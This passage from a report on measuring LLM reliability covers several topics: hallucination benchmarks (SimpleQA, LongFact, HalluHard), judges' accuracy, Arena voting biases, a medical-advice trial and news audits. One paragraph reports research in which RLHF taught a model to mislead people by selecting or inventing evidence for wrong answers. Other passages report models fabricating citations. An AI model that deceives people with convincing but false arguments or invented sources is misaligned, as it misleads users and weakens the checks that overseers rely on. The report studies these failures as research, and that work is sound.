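| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 55% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 54% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 1.1% | 5.6% | – | – |

GPT-5 and o3 scored one point apart on SimpleQA, but without search, o3 made more than five times as many false claims per hundred as GPT-5 in long answers. GPT-4o scored ten points lower than o3 on SimpleQA but made far fewer false claims in both long-form tests. For these three models, SimpleQA accuracy is therefore almost no guide to the accuracy of long answers.

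These results cover only three models from one company, and the charts don't show how much each model wrote. GPT-4o may have kept to safer, more general statements. Still, a statement from GPT-4o was less likely to be false than one from o3, even though GPT-4o had the lower exam score.

Search helped most with biographies, where it cut the error rate by about three quarters for both GPT-5 and o3.

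### HalluHard

By 2025 the leading models had nearly perfect scores on these tests. Fan and colleagues cite hallucination rates of around 1% on LongFact for the GPT-5 family without search, and 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5's reasoning version with search. They built HalluHard to test whether the models were that reliable or the questions had become too easy.

The benchmark has 950 opening questions:

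- **Law** (250): mostly existing questions from research on legal AI tools, plus 50 modelled on California bar exams.
- **Research** (250): questions based on paper abstracts, half from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000.
- **Medicine** (250): exam-style questions based on published clinical guidelines.
- **Coding** (200): programming tasks in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

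A second language model plays the user and asks two natural follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question outside coding includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

To save money, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations per model in each of law, research and medicine and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per answer. Their method is more thorough than SAFE's. One model searches for the cited source, decides after each search whether it has enough evidence, and can open the full text, including PDFs. Another model then checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

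The judge treats coding answers differently, because a function that appears nowhere online may be defined in the answer itself. It reads the whole response and fails it if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, a plausible name for a function that pandas doesn't have.

In the table, the first three columns are shares of checked claims and the coding column is a share of responses.

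| Model | Medicine | Law | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 95.3% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.7% | 63.5% | 92.6% | 54.7% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 52.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 74.0% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 48.8% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.7% | 67.1% | 92.9% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
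| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.1% | 51.8% | 87.3% | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 29.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The average mixes two denominators, so it isn't a share of any one total. For Opus 4.5 with search, about 31% of the claims in the three cited subjects failed.

Search halved Opus 4.5's average and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter. But GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with search in law, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it in coding. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so search probably made little difference in those two cases.

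### Missing sources and unsupported claims

A citation can be wrong because the source does not exist or because it does not support the claim. Fan and colleagues give an example of the second error, in which a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but says its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", which the paper rules out.

Unsupported claims are harder for a reader to catch than missing sources, because checking them means reading the source instead of running a quick search. So it matters which error web search removes. Fan and colleagues publish the rate of missing sources for the research questions. Subtracting it from the overall error rate gives the rate of claims that cite a real source but aren't supported by it.

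| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing sources that don't exist, which was the easiest kind of error to notice. But GPT-5.2-thinking still attached unsupported claims to real sources about as often as it did without search, while Opus 4.5 did so half as often as before.

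Part of the difference between the models may come from what they cite. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model that has seen only a paper's abstract has to guess at the details, while an encyclopedia article is easier to read in full. So Claude's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it reads sources more carefully.

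The first column also includes more than invented sources. Under the published judging instructions for law, a citation fails if any detail in it is wrong, such as the year or the court, and Fan and colleagues describe the instructions for research and medicine as similar. Some of these "missing" sources are therefore real works with a mistake in the reference.

### Size, reasoning and later turns

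Within each family, the more capable models hallucinated less. The average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus 4.5. It was 61.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 69.5% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. In 2023, Min and colleagues similarly found that larger versions of Alpaca and Vicuna wrote more accurate biographies than smaller ones.

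This is good evidence that capability and the quality of long answers rise together, since models in one family share much of their design and training. The pattern held across companies, subjects and models nearly three years apart. But the gain isn't uniform. From GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, the rate fell by more than ten points in law and didn't fall in medicine.

Reasoning before answering had a less consistent effect. It lowered GPT-5's average from 71.8% to 64.8%, but DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models were about equal (76.8% and 75.8%). More reasoning wasn't always better either. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% throughout, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Fan and colleagues suggest that models write longer and more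 detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more chances to make errors.

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, and often saw the same false reference reappear. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 20% of its incorrect first-turn references later. But Opus 4.5 repeated only 4%, so direct repetition can't be the main cause for every model. The follow-up questions may also be harder, because the simulated user has instructions to be specific. Asking the same follow-up questions in new conversations would separate the two explanations.

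In coding, by contrast, models invented less as the conversation went on. Coding conversations tend to move from a broad request such as "build this" to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention.

### Why the same model gets 1% and 87%

Without search, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made false claims about 1% of the time on LongFact and 87.3% of the time on HalluHard's research questions. The two tests differ in their questions, citation requirements and judging.

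The choice of questions can greatly change a model's error rate. LongFact's questions are about topics that many websites cover, while half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers that few people have cited. In OpenAI's own tests, which used the same checker for both benchmarks, the error rates of GPT-5 and o3 were roughly three times as high on FActScore's biographies as on LongFact's questions about people and places. In HalluHard's coding tasks, most models made the fewest errors in Python, the most widely used of the four languages. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, for example, made errors in 49% of its Python responses and 83% of its Elixir ones.

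Models may give more wrong answers about obscure subjects than about imaginary ones. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about little-known artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the work didn't exist. A model may have seen just enough about a real but obscure work to attempt an answer. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that a model gains by guessing whenever it has some chance of being right.

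**Citations.** HalluHard's judge checks whether the cited source supports a claim, whereas LongFact's checkers assess whether the claim is true. HalluHard applies the grounding rule, with the model's own source as the reference. "Jupiter rotates in just under ten hours" is true, but it would count as a hallucination if the model cited an invented reference for it. So a rate of 87% doesn't mean that 87% of the statements were false, and the study doesn't measure how many were.

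Even models that get most facts right have trouble recalling citations from memory. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* quotes a *Nature* report in which the researcher Akari Asai says that GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access. The same report gives GPT-5's error rate on LongFact without browsing as 1.4%. Naboulsi's experiment supports this, since asking fully trained models for citations made them fabricate far more.

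**Judging.** HalluHard's judge is strict and fails a claim with four details if the source supports only three. A checker that reads snippets can't apply that standard consistently. But this difference in strictness probably accounts for much less of the gap than the other two causes. When Fan and colleagues ran SAFE and their own judge on the same claims, the two agreed with people almost equally often. That couldn't have happened if one had passed nearly every claim and the other had failed nearly every claim.

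The LongFact rate is closer to what users will see when they ask general questions about familiar topics. Lawyers or doctors who ask for specific sources and rely on them should expect a rate closer to HalluHard's, at least from models of that generation.

### How far to trust the judge

Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers.

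| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

With so few claims, the ordinary margin of error on 87.9% is about six points either way, so the judge's lead over the OpenAI model could be chance. The bigger question is which way its mistakes go. Let $r$ be the true share of hallucinated claims, $\alpha$ the share of good claims that the judge wrongly fails, and $\beta$ the share of hallucinated claims that it misses. The measured rate is then

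$$m = r(1-\beta) + (1-r)\alpha$$

If the judge disagrees with people on 12% of claims, the true error rate is 12 points below the measured one when every disagreement is a false alarm, and 12 points above it when every disagreement is a miss. For Opus 4.5, which measured 29.6% on research questions with search, the true rate could then be anywhere from about 18% to 42%. Mistakes in both directions would partly cancel, as they did for FActScore's automatic checker, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Even in the worst case, errors of this size couldn't turn 87% into 1%, and they matter less for comparing models if the judge treats all the models alike.

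Very low reported error rates may be underestimates. If a checker marks 1% of claims as wrong, it can't have wrongly failed more than 1% of them, but it may have missed many errors. If it caught only half of the errors, the true rate would be 2%. OpenAI compared a similar grader with people on claims from ordinary ChatGPT answers, and the two agreed 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that the people had missed.

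In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoids part of this problem by asking 29 models about his own life, where he knows the right answers. The best model judges scored an F1 of 0.93 at spotting hallucinations he had already identified. F1 combines the share of flagged statements that are errors with the share of errors that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. One person's biography is a small test, but it suggests that judges can do well when the correct facts are available.

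### Newer models

The models in HalluHard's table date from 2025, and OpenAI has since published figures from an internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the launch post for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, then restored the original ones. In both versions, the newer model's rate was about a third of the older one's or less.

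The levels are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.2% is about fifteen times the 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on ChatGPT-style prompts, but the tests may differ in their questions, their checker and even their denominator, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse in between. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and leaves out the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out a margin of error for the 4.2%, or tell whether the brief drop to 2% was more than noise.

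## Can readers or automatic judges tell a well-written answer from a true one?

Checking a long answer claim by claim is slow, and it doesn't show whether the answer was useful. The usual alternative is to show a person or a model judge two whole answers and ask which is better. Many such votes produce a ranking of models. But voters can only judge what they notice, and a false statement is harder to notice than clumsy wording.

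### From votes to a ranking

On Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous models' replies to their own prompts and vote for one of them or for a tie. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns the votes into scores. It assumes that the chance of model $A$ beating model $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

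A program then finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

Suppose A wins 75% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% of its votes against C. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so A is rated $400\log_{10}3 \approx 191$ points above B. B's odds against C are 1.5 to 1, or 70 points. A is therefore 261 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 82% of votes against C, even if the two have never been compared directly.

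The score measures how often voters prefer a model's answers, but not why they prefer them. If both answers are false, one can still win. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that the ranking of the top models can also depend on very few votes.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

In 2024, Arena began to separate style from content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. They measure the length of each answer and count its headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature $f$, they compare the two answers by

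$$z = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

so 20 extra tokens matter more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens ($z = 0.33$) than between answers of 500 and 520 ($z = 0.02$). They then add the style differences to the Bradley–Terry formula, which in terms of odds becomes

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_A - R_B) + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

The program estimates the style coefficients $\gamma_k$ together with the scores.

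Length mattered most. Its coefficient was 0.249 per standard deviation of difference, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031, according to Arena figures quoted in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes instead of 50%, an advantage of 43 rating points. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

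Arena later added tone and emojis to the adjustment. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which is what a 100-point lead would produce. With this adjustment, Grok-3 dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

Huang and colleagues found larger effects in a smaller experiment. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model to be an assistant, and visitors compared the resulting models with each other and with NVIDIA's own version. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when the answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. NVIDIA's version led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161, but the style adjustment removed that lead, leaving them at 1,094 and 1,095 respectively.

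Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that adjusting a score can take away credit the model earned, because explaining the reasoning could make an answer both longer and better. In a second round of *RSI Arena*, the agents could use the votes to improve their models. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508, and its adjusted score rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's version to 35 below. Its short answers had probably left out things people wanted.

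### Citations as decoration

Citations can also win votes without making an answer more reliable. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes for *Search Arena* on answers from models with web search. In about 800 of the conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Voters apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in the formula fitted to the votes.

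Specialists seem less impressed by the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and extra length had no significant effect. The two studies control for different things, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Both are correlational, and neither tested whether voters noticed false statements.

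### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each output from 1 to 5, and another marked specific kinds of error. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating by 0.95 points, a formatting fault by 0.76 and a factual error by only 0.35. Training a model to earn high ratings would therefore favour guessing over declining to answer, much as scoring it on accuracy does.

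In a second experiment, the researchers used a hidden instruction to vary the tone of the models' answers. It told the models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", told them to be cautious and uncertain, or gave no guidance on tone. Crowdworkers again marked errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that were marked as containing a factual error.

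| Tone of the answers | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers marked the most. They marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at about a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones.

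The researchers' own figures are rough because their 300 answers covered five kinds of instruction (two others varied the complexity of the language). Each figure therefore rests on about 60 answers and has a margin of error of around ten points, so we can't be sure that assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. The gap between the two groups of markers is too large for the margin of error to explain, but the researchers knew what they were testing and could have been biased too.

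Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. If developers train models on such ratings, the models might learn to sound confident. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to write answers people would prefer, using a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. People with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

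People accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 70.2% afterwards, although the model was hardly more accurate. With a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments, the figure rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to select or invent evidence and to write arguments that were consistent but untrue. So better coherence can make a false answer harder to detect.

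People given more than three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens would presumably catch more errors, but ordinary readers often don't take longer. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers checked statements about what a piece of code should do. They took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong statement and 97 seconds when they accepted one, and they were about equally confident either way.

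### Do wrong answers sound less certain?

Readers could sensibly trust a confident answer if models sounded less confident when they were wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 142 factual questions from TriviaQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA. They gave the questions to five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each model saw every question in a complete form, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?", and in a form missing the key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?"

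When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

Two of the researchers marked each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified or assertive ("definitely"). Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, but only 2.1% were assertive. The "qualified" group included both plain statements and answers with words such as "likely", so some of the unhedged answers did contain a weak warning.

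Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference is too small to be much use in telling wrong answers from right ones. The study measures this with AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used to compare benchmarks. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer sounds less certain than a random right one, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The result was 0.56 because most pairs were ties in which neither answer was hedged.

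A reader who ignored every hedged answer would reduce the error rate only from about 44% to 40%. Wrong answers were hedged 27.3% of the time when the question was missing a detail and 22.3% of the time when it was complete, a difference that could be due to chance.

The leading commercial models may be better at this, but Sadi and colleagues didn't test them. They also used the lowest reasoning settings and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which could have discouraged hedging. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The two raters agreed poorly on hedging at first and had to score it again. The researchers later corrected 247 labels, mainly because the raters had counted requests for clarification as wrong answers.

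### What fools a model judge

Model judges have no time limit, but according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier studies found that they favour their own output, and favour longer answers even more than people do.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three judges pairs of answers in which the wrong one had a more impressive style. In one test, the wrong answer cited invented studies. In another, it sounded certain while the right answer sounded doubtful. In a third, it had professional formatting while the right answer was plain text. Each test had 500 pairs, and picking at random would be correct 50% of the time.

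| Judge | Picked the right answer: invented citations | Invented citations, after a warning | Confident tone | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

Confident wording hid errors well from Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, but it hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6, which picked the right answer 99% of the time in the tone test. Its accuracy fell to 79% in the test with invented citations. The study that tested Claude doesn't report how often the judges picked the right answer when neither had been altered, so some mistakes may have nothing to do with style. But both tests used questions from TruthfulQA, and Claude's score on the tone test suggests that it could identify nearly all the correct answers, so the citations probably caused the drop.

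When a judge was warned that citations might mislead it, it recovered much of the loss. Asking it to review its own verdict helped less. Claude often labelled a citation as invented and the claim as false, but still rated its verdict as unbiased.

Warning a judge doesn't work for every bias. When Yin and colleagues told Gemma not to favour longer answers, its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.4%, though having it review its own verdict raised accuracy to 91.6%. Hou and colleagues found that at least 97% of verdicts from four other judges stayed the same when they added an instruction about length.

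### Giving the judge something to check against

Judges do better when they can check facts. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took pairs of long factual answers and added errors to one answer in each pair. When simply asked to pick the better text, GPT-4o chose the one without the added errors 63% of the time. When it could check individual facts with web search, it did so 81% of the time.

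A detailed prompt, which also told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, helped almost as much. It raised the score to 78% without search, and adding search raised it only two more points. Non-expert annotators picked the right text 77% of the time, excluding ties.

A reference answer can make a judge strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a model judge compared answers with official ones and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It accepted about 3% of the answers that people had marked wrong but rejected 15% of those they had marked right, often because they weren't specific enough. Judges without a reference tend instead to accept wrong answers, as Chandak and colleagues found on exam questions.

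*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and found that automatic judges often failed to follow the new answers when these conflicted with what the judge had learned in training. This could protect against a wrong reference answer, but it's a problem when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

### What votes capture and exams miss

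Most of what people ask for can't be judged against a reference answer. Only 19.3% of the prompts in *Search Arena* were simple requests for a fact. The rest asked for things such as recommendations, analysis or creative writing, and the person who asked is often the best judge of whether the answer to such a request was useful. When three experts voted on 100 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different needs rather than mistakes.

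Voters also seem to adapt to the request rather than just reward length. Length affected their votes on simple factual questions less than half as much as it did overall (0.156 compared with 0.334).

In *RSI Arena*, progress on 12 benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human ratings across the ten agent-trained models. This is good evidence that accuracy and the quality people see in free text rise together, although ten models is a small sample. WildBench, which is graded by a model judge, matched the human ratings most closely (0.95). Scores in competition mathematics showed no correlation with them. The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest on the AIME 2026 exam but ranked eighth of ten with voters. It had learned to reason at great length and sometimes used up its limit before answering.

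When the agents trained their models further on the votes, changes in benchmark scores were unrelated to changes in human ratings (correlation −0.19). *Style Outweighs Substance* likewise reports that model judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

The votes were a particularly poor guide to false claims. Before the style adjustment, people rated NVIDIA's version above all ten agent-trained models, but all ten scored higher than it on AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers.

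### Which judge suits which quality

Casual readers are best at judging fluency, which model judges can rate too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and those with factual errors got better ratings than those with bad grammar. Readers can see a grammatical mistake on the page, but to spot a factual error they have to know the fact or look it up.

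Coherence is harder to judge separately. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The workers marked these answers as more self-contradictory and less factual, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Their bad overall impression had apparently affected these marks too. Model judges can search a text for contradictions systematically, but they miss more of them in longer texts.

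Quick votes by readers and unaided model judges don't reliably measure truthfulness. The evidence favours judges with a reference answer or web search, and people with enough time to check the facts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that over 80% of strong judges' verdicts on ordinary chat match human preferences, but this agreement doesn't show that a judge can detect falsehoods, because the people may have missed them too.

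## What errors appear when high-scoring models are put to use?

A benchmark gives a model a complete question and grades the reply. In ordinary use, people leave out details, ask about events that are still unfolding, and act on answers without checking them. The strongest evidence of the resulting errors comes from a randomised trial of medical advice, which tested the same models on the same problems with and without a human user. Product audits and court records provide weaker evidence but cover a wider range of uses.

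### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

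The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which can search the web). People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. A response counted as identifying the problem if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

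The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named a relevant condition, talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' final answers were much worse. Whichever chatbot they used, they named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users'. For example, if a third of the chatbot users' responses named one, about 47% of the control group's did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action.

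On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time alone but 69% of the time in conversation with participants, apparently because participants hadn't told them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

The second loss was larger, at least 34 percentage points, and came after the model had named a relevant condition. It was partly due to the models' answers, which didn't help participants tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants finally gave, 38.7% were on the list, so they did little better than someone picking from the suggestions at random.

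Some errors came from the models alone. In one conversation, a model recommended a partial US phone number and also Australia's emergency number. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The answers were therefore sometimes untruthful and sometimes inconsistent, but probably still fluent. That fluency may have made things worse, since one participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

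The researchers tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% needed to pass, but a model's accuracy on the questions about a scenario was largely unrelated to how well people did on that scenario with the model's help. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

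A more realistic test was not a much better guide to how real people would do. The researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they found different scenarios hard. Their results for choosing a course of action were only weakly related to those of real people. This is a reason for caution about any benchmark with a simulated user, including HalluHard.

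The trial tested only three models, so it can't show whether a much more accurate model would help people more. The models also date from 2024, and the participants acted out illnesses they didn't have. Newer models might ask better questions. GPT-5, for example, usually noticed when a chart was missing from its prompt, but a missing symptom is harder to notice because nothing in the message points to it. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

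### Questions about the news

In the medical trial, the researchers could compare how each model performed with and without a user. Audits of products usually lack that comparison, but they test what the public gets.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is the largest audit of AI assistants' answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

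They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. These figures are shares of answers rather than claims, and they aren't hallucination rates, because an entirely true answer could fail for giving no sources. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31% of answers), ahead of factual accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
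|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini considerably raised the overall share of answers with a significant problem, which was about 34% without it. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as a serious source. It also linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information in the answer.

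The journalists knew their own organisations' reporting well, which helped them spot misquotations. But public broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and want regulators to act. The questions asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users would make that request, and it may have led to some of the false attributions.

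A benchmark might have predicted these problems for questions about simple facts. Leaving sourcing aside, only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which was still changing, and 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Questions with changing or disputed answers caused the most trouble here, and SimpleQA, for example, excludes them. A plain accuracy score also couldn't have revealed Gemini's sourcing problem, because it doesn't measure whether a link supports the answer.

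The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025. Among answers that the BBC rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The second study switched to free versions, so the products may have improved by more than that. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% compared with 3% in the earlier study.

Suzgun and colleagues ran a more recent test in 2026, but they counted correct answers to specific questions rather than rating whole replies, so their results can't show whether the 45% has fallen.

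### The same question every day

The broadcasters collected their answers within a few weeks and rated each one separately. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, studied how answers change over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the answers to 22 questions by hand. Some of these questions were simple factual ones, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

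The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claim behind some of the more sensitive ones. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes this as encouraging, because models had made dozens of major errors in an earlier trial of how they assess false claims.

Some chatbots gave outdated information as if it were current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave a rule from one UK nation as if it applied in all four. Such an answer can be true of England and still mislead a reader in Scotland about their rights. There were also a few clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model stopped answering coherently.

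A test that asks each question once can easily miss answers that change from day to day. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on four days out of five, it will be wrong on about 14 days in ten weeks, but a single test has an 80% chance of recording a correct answer. Repeated sampling, as in Humanity's First Exam, would reveal the variation that comes from picking tokens at random, though testers would have to repeat it over weeks to detect changes caused by new search results or a product update.

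Full Fact chose its 22 questions because they matter to the public, so the results can't show how often chatbots make errors in general. They are better evidence of the kinds of error that persist in 2026. In most of them, the chatbot misses that the right answer depends on the date or on where the reader lives, and exam questions usually avoid both complications.

### Summaries of hospital records

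A model that summarises a hospital patient's record shouldn't need to recall facts from training, because the facts are in the record, but errors still occur. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records. The preprint covers 706 summaries from a seven-hospital system.

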